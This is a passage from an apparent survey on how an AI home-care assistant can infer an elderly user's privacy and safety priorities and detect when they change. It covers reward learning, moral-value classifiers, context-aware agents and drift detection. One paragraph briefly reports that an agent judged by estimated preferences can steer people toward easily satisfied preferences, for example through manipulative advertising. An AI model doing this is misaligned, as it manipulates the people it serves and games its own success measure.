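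So Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how a person plans. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, but an observer could still mistake someone who maximises a reward for someone who minimises its opposite. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. They tested both versions on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had known biases, such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the bias helped a little, but the neural network used as the planner was inexact, and its errors outweighed the benefit. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of human bias did better.

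The assumption of a constant planner is also doubtful for people. Shah and colleagues concede that someone may well have different biases in different tasks. If an assistant that watches for change makes this assumption, it rules out the painkiller explanation before looking at any evidence.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three most common models of how preferences lead to behaviour: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a variant based on entropy. Under all three, an arbitrarily small mistake about either how much the person discounts the future or how actions lead to outcomes can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one (an error of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). An assistant has to guess both how the woman weighs tonight's privacy against a fall next winter and how likely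 a fall is.

These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and co-authors in which wrong models did lead to large errors, but better models to smaller ones. They also cite Freedman and co-authors, who found that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic for the inference. The assistant makes this kind of mistake when it doesn't know the phone is broken and thinks she could have rung her daughter.

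Skalse and Abate also show that, with the Boltzmann and entropy models, little ambiguity remains as long as the agent uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it learned it. But none of the three models can guarantee good behaviour in a different environment. An estimate can therefore look excellent for months even if it was never reliable in other situations. Moving to a new situation then exposes an old error, even though the person has not changed.

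*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) relaxes the assumptions in a way that would suit a home better. People demonstrating a task to a robot pay attention to some of its features and neglect others, so their demonstrations are poor evidence about the neglected ones. The robot requests further demonstrations with those features in mind. It then treats both sets as coming from one reward function under different patterns of attention, whereas an ordinary method would pool them as equally informative. In the flat, a woman who has never thought about falling, and then reads about a neighbour's fall, may start to share only because the risk is on her mind. A method that allows for attention can at least represent that explanation.

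### Most changes of situation don't matter

The situation in the flat changes every day. In the week the nurse arrived, the clocks also went back, the chemist switched to a different pill box, the neighbours left on holiday and the heating came on. Judging by her behaviour that week, any of these could have caused the rise in sharing. If the assistant doubted its estimate after every such change, it would never have a usable one, but if it ignored them all, it would miss the nurse's arrival.

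The assistant cannot feasibly learn the effect of every combination of features. Twenty features that can each be present or absent make 1,048,576 contexts, and at one decision per evening the assistant would need about 2,870 years to see each once. It can learn faster by treating similar contexts alike, but only if it already knows which differences it can ignore.

Designers can supply some of that knowledge by listing the features likely to matter, such as visitors, illness and who will see the data, but they can't list them all. McKinlay and colleagues trace one of the main risks of autonomous agents to people's inability to anticipate all the situations an agent may end up in, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called "unforeseen instantiation". In the experiment with painful shocks, for instance, few designers would have thought to list whether somebody had already suffered.

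A language model can guess which changes are relevant without a list, because it has read a great deal about nurses and very little about pill boxes changing anyone's view of privacy. That should help with common cases, but relevance also depends on the person. For this woman, the pill box might matter most if its new labels show visitors which illness she has and she has given up on hiding the illness from her family.

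### The agent's own actions limit what it sees

Suppose the assistant has learned that she usually declines to share the record, and stops offering so as not to bother her. It then has no chance to see her accept. The log shows no sharing on any later evening, whatever she wants, so it stays consistent with an estimate that may be months out of date.

A panel that lets her reverse the decision is better, but only if she uses it. If she now wants to share but walks to the hallway to change the setting on only one evening in ten, the probability that two weeks pass without a reversal is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%, so a lack of reversals is weak evidence that she agrees.

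Some changes stay hidden even when she answers every time. In the earlier figures, sharing the full record suits her only if *w* is below 0.375. If her *w* drops from 0.9 to 0.5, her priorities have changed a lot, but she will still decline exactly as before. Suppose she then has a fall, so that sharing adds 0.9 to her safety instead of 0.3, and the threshold rises to about 0.64. With *w* at 0.5, she now wants her family to have the record, but an assistant that still believes *w* is 0.9 withholds it. Her earlier answers didn't reveal the change because the assistant had only asked about one kind of sharing.

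A different offer would have revealed the change. If a short summary gave the same safety with a privacy loss of 0.2 instead of 0.5, anyone whose *w* is below 0.6 would accept it, so she would have refused it before the change and accepted it afterwards.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this. The paper compares two environments in which the same optimal behaviour rules out different numbers of reward functions. A learner that sees only the environment that rules out fewer can end up with a reward function that fails in the other, whereas a learner taught in the other can act well in both. The paper concludes that examples should come from several environments, and that when the number of questions is limited, somebody has to choose both the environments and the questions to ask in them. It assumes a teacher who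 makes these choices, but in the flat the assistant's own habits determine them by default.

An agent can also create misleading evidence through its own actions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like them. The same can happen in home care without any bad intent. If the panel has "share" already selected and the woman goes to bed without touching it, the assistant may count that as consent, raise its estimate of how much she values safety and become more confident that "share" is the right default. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an agent that scores its success by an estimate of someone's preferences can sometimes raise the score by steering the person towards behaviour that fits easily satisfied preferences.

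### The measuring tool can shift

An assistant that estimates its user's values from conversation needs a *value classifier*, a program that turns words into evidence about values. The classifier learns from texts that people have labelled by hand. Its output can change with the topic even when the speaker's priorities stay the same, because people express the same value differently in different settings. For example, people express concern for safety by talking about seat belts when the topic is driving and about face masks when it is COVID-19.

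Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, measured how much this matters. They used 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including the Black Lives Matter movement, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators had labelled each tweet with any of ten moral values and vices, such as care, cheating and loyalty, or as non-moral. The classifier was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to such tasks. They treated each topic in turn as new and the other six as familiar.

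The scores below are averages over the seven turns. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 100. The weighted score gives more weight to common labels, while the unweighted score counts every label equally.

| What the classifier learned from | Weighted F1 on the new topic | Unweighted F1 on the new topic |
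|---|---|---|
| Six other topics | 64.8 | 45.1 |
| The new topic only | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| Six other topics, then the new one | 74.2 | 54.2 |
| All seven together | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Nothing (calls every tweet non-moral) | 46.0 | 5.6 |

Some of what a classifier learns from six topics clearly applies to a seventh, but how much performance drops depends on the topic. On the Hurricane Sandy tweets, a classifier trained only on the other topics had a weighted score of 49.2, compared with 65.3 for one trained on that topic. On a set of tweets with hate speech and offensive language, very few of which had a moral label, the classifier trained on other topics did worse than labelling every tweet non-moral.

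Classifying tweets on six topics after learning from only one was much harder, with an unweighted score of 30.7. This is closer to the position of an assistant that has only heard its user talk about the household. Tweets with a moral label that the classifier called non-moral made up 42% of its errors, compared with 26% for a classifier that had learned from those six topics.

An assistant could easily mistake that kind of error for a change in values. Suppose, with invented figures, that the woman mentions her privacy ten times a month. The classifier catches eight of ten mentions when she talks about the household, but only four of ten when she talks about her health. After her fall, she talks mostly about her health, so the monthly count drops from about eight to about four. She seems to care about half as much about privacy as she did, although she still mentions it as often.

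Retraining the classifier on the new topic improves its performance there but worsens it on the old topics. In experiments by Liscio and colleagues, retraining lowered the weighted score on the six old topics from 73.4 to 66.2 and the unweighted score from 66.1 to 54.9. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Retraining on only a tenth of the new tweets gave most of the benefit and caused less forgetting, but still caused some.

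The human labels are also uncertain. Annotators often disagreed about which values a tweet expressed, and in every test, more than half of the classifier's supposed errors matched the judgement of at least one annotator. But the share of errors that no annotator supported rose from 26% on familiar topics to 50% when the classifier was trained on only one other topic. The tweets were all in English and about American affairs, and people write differently on Twitter than they talk at home.

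*Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting* (2022) also found that shifts in moral content and language across seven social movements coincided with shifts in classifier performance, and that adapting to these shifts improved the results by up to 12.1%. *What does a text classifier learn about morality* (2023) makes the more general point that, for a classifier, the source of its training texts is the context.

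Newer language models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (2024) compared models that had learned from labelled examples with models that had not, and found that authority, purity and loyalty were hard for both. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports F1 scores for loyalty, on a scale from 0 to 1, of about 0.57 for a model trained and tested on Twitter posts and 0.41 for one trained and tested on Reddit posts. The model trained on Twitter scored 0.06 when tested on Reddit posts.

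*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) brings together 16 labelled datasets based on four theories of morals and values. It found that a general language model prompted to score all the related values at once did better than specially trained classifiers across several domains. An assistant built this way has less need to retrain on each new topic, which reduces the risk that it forgets what it learned before.

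But a higher average score doesn't guarantee that the errors are the same across topics, which an assistant needs in order to compare January with June. Its estimates also come from a different model whenever its provider replaces the old one. An easy safeguard is to keep some of the January conversations, with the user's permission, and have the new model rate them too. If it rates her concern for privacy in January lower than the old model did, at least part of the apparent change since then came from switching models.

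## What does research on context-aware multi-agent systems offer?

If the assistant in the flat could detect that a nurse was staying, it could explain the sudden rise in sharing without changing its estimate of the woman's values. *Context-aware* systems are programs that detect such circumstances and adapt to them. Many belong to *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents with their own information and goals share an environment and cooperate or compete. The home-care assistant would be part of one if it agreed with an agent on the daughter's phone on what to send and when.

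### From sensor readings to a decision

Du, Thudumu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Context-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, divide a context-aware system's process into three stages. The agent first acquires raw readings from its own sensors, a central server or other agents. It then interprets them, so that movement in two rooms at once, several nights running, might mean that the woman has an overnight guest. Finally, it uses the result to choose an action or passes it on to other agents. For multi-agent systems, the survey divides the process into five stages, which are sensing, learning, reasoning, predicting and acting.

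In this account, each item of context has a type, a value, a time, a source and a confidence level. The assistant might record the guest as "overnight guest: yes, Tuesday 23:10, motion sensors, 80%". By Friday, it can see that the entry is three days old and comes from sensors that sometimes mistake a cat for a visitor. A value estimate could carry the same labels, so that the assistant could at least check how old its evidence was.

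The way an agent stores context affects what it can conclude. The simplest format is a list of names and values, such as "visitor = Maria", which is easy to extend but leaves out how the items relate. An *ontology*, a formal description of concepts and their relations, can record that Maria and her colleague Ewa are both nurses. If Ewa takes over, an assistant with an ontology can reuse what it learned during Maria's stay, while one with a plain list has only a new name. Ontologies are hard to understand and maintain, though, and all the navigation systems in the survey's overview use plain lists.

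Agents also need a way to decide which past experience applies now. In *case-based reasoning*, an agent measures how similar each past case *v* is to the present context *c*, and retrieves the cases whose similarity *g*(*c*, *v*) reaches a threshold α. Suppose the assistant describes each evening by 20 features and defines similarity as the share of features that match. An evening that differs from an ordinary one only in the nurse's presence is 95% similar. An evening on which the clocks have changed, the pill box is new and the heating is on is 85% similar. With a threshold of 90%, the assistant wrongly applies its old evidence on the evening with the nurse and wrongly rejects it on the evening with the three harmless changes. No other threshold gets both right, because the similarity measure gives the nurse and the pill box equal weight.

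Du and colleagues describe a related method by Julien and co-authors, which arranges items of context in a network and gives each link a weight. The method uses these weights to compute how far each item is from the agent's current position, so the agent can concentrate on nearby items and update the distances as it moves. This keeps the search manageable, since even 20 items have 190 possible connections. But the weights play the same role as the similarity measure, so if they don't reflect what matters to the woman, the agent will concentrate on the wrong items.

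The survey also classes a user's preferences as context, alongside location, calendar and weather. This is sensible for many applications. A restaurant recommendation, for example, depends on both where someone is and what they like. But it makes preferences one more input for the agent to collect, and a system can be context-aware in this sense without checking whether a user's location changes their preferences.

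### Xipho: which decisions depend on context?

*Xipho* (Murukannaiah and Singh, 2014) is a method for building context-aware personal agents. Developers start from the agent's decisions and only then consider sensors. The method extends Tropos, an older method that describes software in terms of actors, their goals and their plans.

Their example is an app that sets a phone to ring loudly, vibrate or stay silent. The phone's owner wants people to be able to reach him, wants to work without interruption and doesn't want to disturb anyone nearby. The developer goes through these goals to find where context matters. Context may determine which plan to follow, which of two conflicting goals should take priority, or how well a plan serves a vague goal such as not disturbing others. The agent may also need information about someone else's context, such as whether a caller has an emergency.

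The developer adds context to the design only at those points. Whether the phone should ring or vibrate depends partly on noise, so the app must check whether the room is noisy or quiet. The finished design is a set of rules. For an urgent call, for example, the phone rings if the room is noisy and vibrates if it is quiet.

This is a good way to keep pill boxes out of the model. A developer who asks "what could change whether she wants to share tonight?" will produce a much shorter list than one who asks "what can the sensors detect?". But it depends on the developer answering correctly, and Murukannaiah and Singh acknowledge that there may be nobody who knows an agent's contextual requirements in advance, and that these requirements change as people use the agent.

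One partial solution is to leave some categories open. The developer specifies that the owner's activity matters, and the owner later names the activities to distinguish, such as working, driving and dining. A separate program, the *middleware*, asks the owner for these activities, learns to recognise them from sensor data and supplies the results to any app that needs them. *Platys*, by Murukannaiah, Fogues and Singh, presents a framework built around this kind of middleware.

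In the flat, the developer could leave open the category "people whose presence changes what I want to share". The woman might name her son and her doctor. She probably wouldn't name a nurse before she had one to stay, so something would have to prompt the assistant to ask again later.

Murukannaiah and Singh tested Xipho with 46 students on a graduate computer science course, who worked alone or in small teams for eight weeks. Some used Xipho and others used plain Tropos. Once they had practised, the Xipho teams took significantly less time to design an application (p = 0.046) and found it easier (p = 0.01). Students who then checked others' designs found the Xipho ones easier to understand (p = 0.029), but not significantly more complete (p = 0.206).

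These results concern the developers' experience. The study did not test whether a finished agent recognised contexts correctly or suited its user. Murukannaiah and Singh conjectured that Xipho would also make agents feel more natural to use, but were still looking for a practical way to study this.

### Elessar: separate priorities for each context

Xipho connects context to goals and plans, and *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) connects it to values. Elessar's agents store a person's priorities as statements of the form "in context *c*, value *A* comes before value *B*". In the paper's running example, a student called Frank uses an app that shares his location. At a mathematics olympiad, he puts pleasure and recognition before privacy, so his agent stores two statements labelled "olympiad", one ranking pleasure above privacy and the other ranking recognition above privacy.

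A context in Elessar consists of the place, the people there and what they are doing. The context changes when Frank goes somewhere else or someone joins him, and the agent then chooses again using the priorities for the new context. This is the right way to handle a context shift, because the agent keeps Frank's olympiad priorities when he leaves and can use them at the next olympiad.

The arrangement needs a set of priorities for every context, which Ajmeri and colleagues got from a survey. They asked 58 university students whether they would share their location with everyone, friends, companions or nobody in eight situations, such as hiking at night, being stuck in a hurricane or visiting a bar with a fake ID. The students answered twice, and the second time they were told which values each choice would promote or harm. One respondent would share with everyone from a graduation ceremony,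 for pleasure and recognition, and from a hurricane, mainly for security. The same respondent would share with nobody from the bar, for privacy.

Elessar also considers the other people a decision affects. When Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square, sharing Frank's location reveals Harold's too, and Harold cares a great deal about privacy. For each person and each value, the agent calculates how far an option falls short of the best available result, then multiplies the shortfall by the weight that person gives the value.

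| Share with | Total weighted shortfall | Largest single shortfall | Combined score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 (Harold's privacy) | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6.0 | 4 (Harold's privacy) | 1.00 |
| Frank's mother only | 5.0 | 2 (Frank's pleasure or recognition) | 0.17 |

The total alone would favour sharing with everyone. The combined score puts the total and the largest single shortfall on the same scale and weights them equally, and it favours telling only Frank's mother. Frank's priorities are the same as before, and the agent is protecting his uncle, but someone who saw only Frank's sharing log might conclude that he had begun to care more about privacy.

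Ajmeri and colleagues then simulated 580 agents whose preferences came from the survey. At each of 2,000 steps, every simulated user moved to another of the eight places and their agent chose what to share. With Elessar, the average benefit per interaction was 1.305, compared with 1.276 when agents took a majority vote and 1.226 when each agent considered only its own user. The difference was much larger for the person who did worst in an interaction, who averaged −0.568 with Elessar, −1.154 with majority voting and −1.138 when agents considered only their own user. In a simulated society where most people were relaxed about privacy, majority voting produced a very slightly higher average benefit, but the worst-off person still did better with Elessar.

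That supports Elessar as a way of balancing several people's interests. It provides no evidence about recognising contexts or noticing outdated priorities, because every agent in the simulation was given its user's exact location, and all the strategies used the same correct preferences. Ajmeri and colleagues say that sensing context is outside the scope of their work, and acknowledge that even a larger survey could hardly cover every possible context.

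### Recognising contexts over a lifetime

*Lifelong Personal Context Recognition* (Bontempelli, Rodas Britez and colleagues, 2022) summarises several years' work at the University of Trento and focuses on recognising context. The researchers want a program to identify at any moment where its user is, what is going on, who else is there, which objects are around and what state the user is in. The program stores each context as a network of these elements, and a person's life as a sequence of these networks.

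In this scheme, a new context begins when the location or the event changes. This works for a student who goes from a lecture to the library, but less well for the woman in the flat, who is at home almost all the time. A nurse's week-long stay starts a new context only if the program registers it as an event. The woman's unsteadiness after the fall is a change in her personal state, which does not start a new context by itself, although it might affect her priorities more than any change of room.

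The program learns from sensor readings paired with the user's own descriptions of the situation. The group's main data set covers 158 university students over four weeks. Some descriptions are wrong because people make mistakes or don't pay attention. People also describe the same place differently, for example as "central park" one day and "municipal gardens" the next. The group handles these problems with *sceptical learning*, in which the program asks the user to check a new description when it is confident that the description conflicts with what it has learned. It can also show earlier examples that explain why it questioned the description.

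Sometimes, though, the user's description is right and the world has changed. A student who used to study in the library goes there less often after her final exams, and is less likely to be studying when she does. After she graduates, different friends and libraries matter to her. Bontempelli and colleagues call changes of this second kind *knowledge drift*, because they affect the concepts and relations the program uses as well as the frequency of what it observes. They point out that different kinds of knowledge drift look similar in the data, so the program cannot tell them apart by itself. Their algorithm detects drift automatically and then asks the user what kind it was.

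The assistant in the flat faces the same difficulty when a nurse's visit and a change of mind both predict 80% sharing. Asking is the obvious remedy there too, but the Trento program would not find out whether a student still minds Anna knowing where she is, though it might find out that the two no longer study together.

Bontempelli and colleagues report that automatic recognition works "with some degree of success", but their summary gives no accuracy figures. They also leave open when to ask a question and how to avoid annoying or confusing people with many questions of different kinds. Four weeks of data from students can show that recognition is possible in daily life, but not how well a program would follow the same person for years.

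### Weights that depend on the context

Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose a model in which the context directly changes how a person's values are weighted. The weights sum to 1 in each context but can differ between contexts. To score an option, the model multiplies each value's weight in the present context by how far the option serves that value, then adds the results.

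This example applies the model to the flat, using invented figures. On a scale from −1 (badly harms the value) to 1 (fully serves it), sharing the record scores 0.2 for privacy and 0.9 for safety, while withholding it scores 0.9 for privacy and 0.3 for safety. On an ordinary evening, the woman's weights are 0.7 for privacy and 0.3 for safety. After a fall, they are 0.3 for privacy and 0.7 for safety.

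| Context | Score for sharing | Score for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 |
| After a fall | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48 |

The assistant withholds the record before the fall and shares it afterwards. The switch comes when the weight on privacy drops below about 0.46.

A separate part of the model, the *grounding*, gives the figures for how far each option serves each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a society agree on the grounding but each have their own weights. In their model, the grounding depends on the option but not on the context, so a fall can affect the scores only through the weights.

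That could misrepresent what happened. The woman's weights may still be 0.7 and 0.3, but withholding the record may have become so dangerous that its value for her safety has fallen from 0.3 to −0.8. Withholding then scores 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39, and sharing wins narrowly with 0.41. Both explanations fit her choice about the record, but they have different consequences for other decisions. If her weights have reversed, the assistant should expect her to give up privacy for safety in everything it does for her that evening. If only the danger of withholding the record has changed, it should keep protecting her privacy elsewhere, for instance by not telling her family who came to visit. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list context-dependent groundings as one of the challenges for future work.

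The model would learn from two sets of comparisons between pairs of options. In the first, experts judge which option serves a given value better. In the second, the person compares the options, and each comparison comes with a description of the context. Training gives priority to matching the experts' judgements, then finds a rule that turns the features of a context into weights that fit the person's comparisons.

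Because the rule works from features, it produces weights for any context, including one with no training examples. Suppose the assistant has examples from ordinary evenings and from evenings after a fall, but none with a nurse in the house. On the nurse's first evening, the assistant still calculates weights and chooses the option with the higher score. The examples contain no evidence about a nurse's effect, so the weights may be the same as they would be without her, or they may depend on arbitrary details of the rule. Either way, the output is two numbers that sum to 1, as it is for a familiar kind of evening, so it doesn't show that the context is new. A safer design would also report how far the present context is from the training examples, and ask the woman when the distance is large.

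Predicting from features still leaves the assistant with far less to learn than Elessar's separate entry for every context. If each of twenty yes-or-no features shifts the balance between privacy and safety by a fixed amount, the assistant has to learn only 21 numbers (a starting point and 20 shifts) instead of over a million entries. It could also discover which features are irrelevant, because their shifts would be close to zero. But the effects of features that change together are hard to separate, such as a nurse's arrival and a new pill box in the same week. The assumption of fixed shifts also fails if a nurse's presence makes the woman less concerned about privacy on most evenings but more concerned when she is ill.

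A flexible rule can also produce differences that make no sense, such as giving a person different priorities at 9:00 and at 9:01, an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. They advise designers to limit the number of contexts that lead to different weights and, if possible, to make the link between contexts and weights understandable, for example by grouping similar contexts or using explicit rules. This is sensible, since few people's values change from one minute to the next. But if the limit is too low, the model will merge contexts that the person treats differently, and its errors will look like her inconsistency.

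The proposal is a three-page extended abstract. The group behind it had not yet implemented or tested it, and planned to start with data on how people choose routes. The same group's *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* develops the learning part of the proposal for sequences of decisions. Each step earns a separate reward for each value, and an agent's value system is a weighted sum of these rewards. The method learns both the rewards and the weights from comparisons and demonstrations. It uses one weighted sum for each agent rather than one for each context.

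The group tested that method in two simulations, one with firefighters and one with drivers on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the firefighting simulation, the method had particular difficulty learning how far actions served each value. In the driving simulation, the weights were hard to learn because the values were correlated. If the quickest route is usually also the least polluting, a driver who takes it may care about time, clean air or both. The same ambiguity would arise in the flat if the woman's daughter rang every time she received the record, because the woman might be sharing it for safety or for company. The simulated agents acted mainly on their values, whereas real people often act out of habit.

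### Norms as signals of a new context

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how people should behave, and it often comes with a condition. For example, Frank has promised to keep his mother informed of his location whenever he is away from home, and Harold has forbidden him to publish Harold's location. In Elessar, the agent first identifies the context and then works out which norms apply. An assistant could also reason from norms to context. If a different norm has begun to apply, people are probably treating the situation as different, so the assistant has a reason to check whether its estimate of a person's values still applies.

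This could help with the problem of too many features. Suppose the agency that employs the nurse requires her to report every fall to a doctor. Her arrival brings a new rule about who learns what, while the new pill box and the clock change don't. The assistant can therefore treat her arrival as potentially important before seeing how the woman behaves around a nurse. But it can't tell from the rule how the woman ranks privacy and safety, since the rule applies to every patient the agency looks after. And some changes that matter a great deal to her, such as a quarrel with her son, bring no new norm.

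It can also be informative when people break norms. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers groups of people and agents that act under common rules. It describes a group's values and norms as being in *equilibrium* when members can follow both the norms and their own values. The equilibrium can end when members join or leave, their priorities change, or new technology or regulations make a norm obsolete. For instance, a vaccination requirement may remain in force after the pandemic that justified it has ended.

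Ajmeri and colleagues argue that a single breach may be noise, but a pattern of them indicates a conflict between values and norms. Suppose the woman has agreed with her family to send the record every Sunday. She may simply forget one Sunday, but if she skips six in a row, something has probably changed, though it may be the agreement rather than her priorities. Perhaps her daughter now rings every evening and nobody needs the record any more.

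The paper proposes that an agent re-examine its stored priorities when it repeatedly finds no course of action that satisfies both the values and the norms well enough, and that it ask the person if necessary. This trigger is more specific than a general feeling that something is odd. But the paper is a research agenda with no experiments, and it leaves open how large or persistent a conflict must be to prompt re-examination.

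Obeying a norm is even harder to interpret than breaking one. Ajmeri and colleagues note that current measures don't distinguish people who comply because they have accepted a norm from people who comply because they fear the consequences of breaking it. If the woman sends the record every Sunday only because her son gets angry otherwise, an assistant that treats this habit as evidence of her priorities will overestimate how much she cares about safety. Norms can also change people's values over time, so a new norm might first cause a context shift and later a value change.

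In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) give another reason for caution about inferring values from individual actions. They argue that values often influence behaviour indirectly, through norms and routines, and that people make short-term compromises without changing their values. In one example, an employee who values transparency withholds information from a client during a negotiation because her manager told her to. In another, someone who normally cycles drives to work in a storm and makes up for it by not using the car at the weekend.

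The second example is a problem for any model that scores each decision separately. A woman who shares her record on Sunday to make up for a week of silence may have wanted the same balance between privacy and safety all week, but such a model would show her priorities reversing for one evening. Tzeng and Dignum conclude that utility functions, including weighted sums, need to take time into account. A contextual value system could do this to some extent by treating "days since the family last heard anything" as a feature of the context, but a designer would have to think to include it.

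Tzeng and Dignum also object to fixed rules, which need a condition for every exception and tend to ignore differences between people. They recommend that agents reason about values over long periods and that researchers develop better theories of how values depend on each other and change. Their claim that people tend to return to their values after a compromise is plausible and fits the surveys in which security became more important in a crisis and then fell back. But they offer no experiment of their own and acknowledge that it is unclear when a temporary deviation has become permanent.

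They also claim that multi-agent systems are the right framework for value alignment, because people's values differ and agents need ways to negotiate. This is convincing for their example of a city's land-use plan, where developers, residents and campaigners want different things, but less so for one person whose priorities change. The multi-agent view helps an assistant recognise when someone else's interests explain a choice, as they did in Times Square, but agents cannot find out by negotiating with each other whether the woman has changed her mind.

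### Knowing the context is not enough

An assistant could easily adopt several of these ideas. It could keep separate estimates for different contexts instead of overwriting one with another, label each with its date and source, and let the woman add contexts the designers had not foreseen. It could also ask her what has changed when the data fit several explanations equally well.

This research does not give an agent a tested way to find out which contexts change a person's priorities. Xipho relies on the developer and the user to specify these contexts, and Elessar relies on a survey. Axies also needs someone to define the contexts first. The Trento group's program recognises situations but does not estimate what people value in them. Only the contextual value system is meant to learn from a person's choices how context affects their priorities, but designers still choose the features,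 and nobody has yet shown that it works.

Research on newer agents built on language models has not filled this gap. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 publications and describes human value systems as elastic and dependent on context. But it covers universal values and those of nations, industries and organisations, and explicitly excludes the values of individuals.

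Recognising contexts better would not solve the whole problem. Suppose the woman decides, with no nurse and no fall, that she would rather have her family know how she is, and her weight on privacy on ordinary evenings drops from 0.7 to 0.4. Sharing now scores 0.62 and withholding 0.54. The assistant correctly recognises an ordinary evening, retrieves the old weight of 0.7 and withholds the record. Its confidence that it has identified the context is justified, but is not evidence that the weights stored for that context are still right. The assistant has to check the weights by comparing the choices they predict with the choices she makes, which is a task for statistical tests for change.

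## How can an agent detect that an estimate has stopped fitting?

Each evening the assistant in the flat can predict whether the woman will share her record, and then see what she does. If its estimate of her priorities no longer fits, its predictions should get worse. Some predictions will be wrong by chance even when the estimate fits, so the assistant needs a rule for when to stop trusting it.

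### Different situations or different choices

Before applying any rule, the assistant has to decide what to monitor. It could track how often she shares, but that can change for two different reasons. In this invented example, each month has 30 evenings, and a nurse stays for ten of them in the second month.

| Month | Ordinary evenings | Evenings with a nurse | Overall sharing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
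| First | 30, of which she shares 20% | None | 20% |
| Second | 20, of which she shares 20% | 10, of which she shares 80% | 40% |
| Third | 30, of which she shares 40% | None | 40% |

In the second month, the overall rate doubles to 40%, although she chooses exactly as before on ordinary evenings. In the third month, she shares twice as often on ordinary evenings, but the overall rate stays at 40%. An assistant that monitors only the overall rate will therefore raise an alarm in the second month and miss the change in the third.

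*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from a record of past decisions, sorts changes by the part of the decision problem they affect. Its central question is which part of the record has become unreliable. All the evidence about ordinary evenings is still good in the second month, but in the third it is out of date and may do harm, because behaviour that was right under the old preferences is now a bad example. The survey warns that this particularly affects agents trained to imitate their past successes.

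So the assistant should monitor her choices separately in each context. But evidence then builds up slowly. If a nurse comes only on Tuesdays, five observations take five weeks. As a compromise, the assistant can keep one running score and compare each choice with what it expected in that evening's context. Sharing on an evening when the nurse comes then doesn't count as a surprise. This works only if the assistant recognises the context. The worked examples below avoid the issue by considering only ordinary evenings, on which her sharing rate rises from 20% to 80%.

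### Gradual forgetting

The simplest approach doesn't involve detecting anything. The assistant keeps updating its estimate and gives old evidence less and less weight.

A plain average of all past evenings changes too slowly. After 90 evenings at 20%, it takes another 90 at 80% to bring the average up to 50%. A *sliding window* avoids this by averaging only the most recent evenings, such as the last five. An *exponential moving average* uses every evening but gives older ones less weight. Each evening, the new estimate is β times the old estimate plus (1 − β) times the latest observation, which is 1 if she shared and 0 if she didn't.

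With β = 0.9, an estimate that starts at 0.2 has an average value of 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ after *n* evenings at the new rate. This average is 0.26 after one evening, passes 0.5 after seven and passes 0.75 after 24. With a smaller β, the estimate adjusts faster, but an unrepresentative evening also distorts it more. A single shared evening lifts the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6 with β = 0.5, compared with 0.28 with β = 0.9.

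Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, use both kinds of average in a memory for assistants built on language models. After every turn of a conversation, their system scores five traits: tone, length, emotional tone, information density and formality. For each trait, it combines a sliding-window average and an exponential average into one estimate. It then puts the estimates into words and adds them to the language model's instructions, for example by asking for a humorous and brief answer.

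The gap between the two averages also signals change, because the window average reacts sooner. The system divides the gap by a measure of how much the averages vary, and if the result exceeds a threshold, it can rewrite the instructions or reorganise the memory. In the flat, with a window of five evenings and β = 0.9, the window average would be about 0.80 and the slower average about 0.45 five evenings after the change, a gap of 0.35. The gap would shrink to 0.21 after ten evenings and 0.07 after twenty as the slower average catches up, so an assistant that doesn't check the gap during the transition will miss the signal.

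Sun and colleagues added their method to four existing memory systems and tested them on LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations with questions about what was said. They scored answers using F1, which here measures the overlap in content between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. Every system improved on questions about time, and the best rose from 17.55 to 23.23 with a 7-billion-parameter language model. F1 changed little on other questions, and in one case it fell from 7.61 to 6.03.

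These results provide little evidence that the method detects changes. LoCoMo's questions test memory of a conversation, and nobody checked whether the signal appeared when a preference changed. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that stopped updating the five traits after the first five turns. This version kept about half of the improvement in three of the four memory systems, so much of the benefit seems to come from having any description of the user, whether or not it is current.

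The traits also concern style, which is much easier to observe than values. Even so, the system estimates the user's preferred length from the length of the assistant's own replies. An assistant that has been long-winded for weeks could conclude that its user likes long answers.

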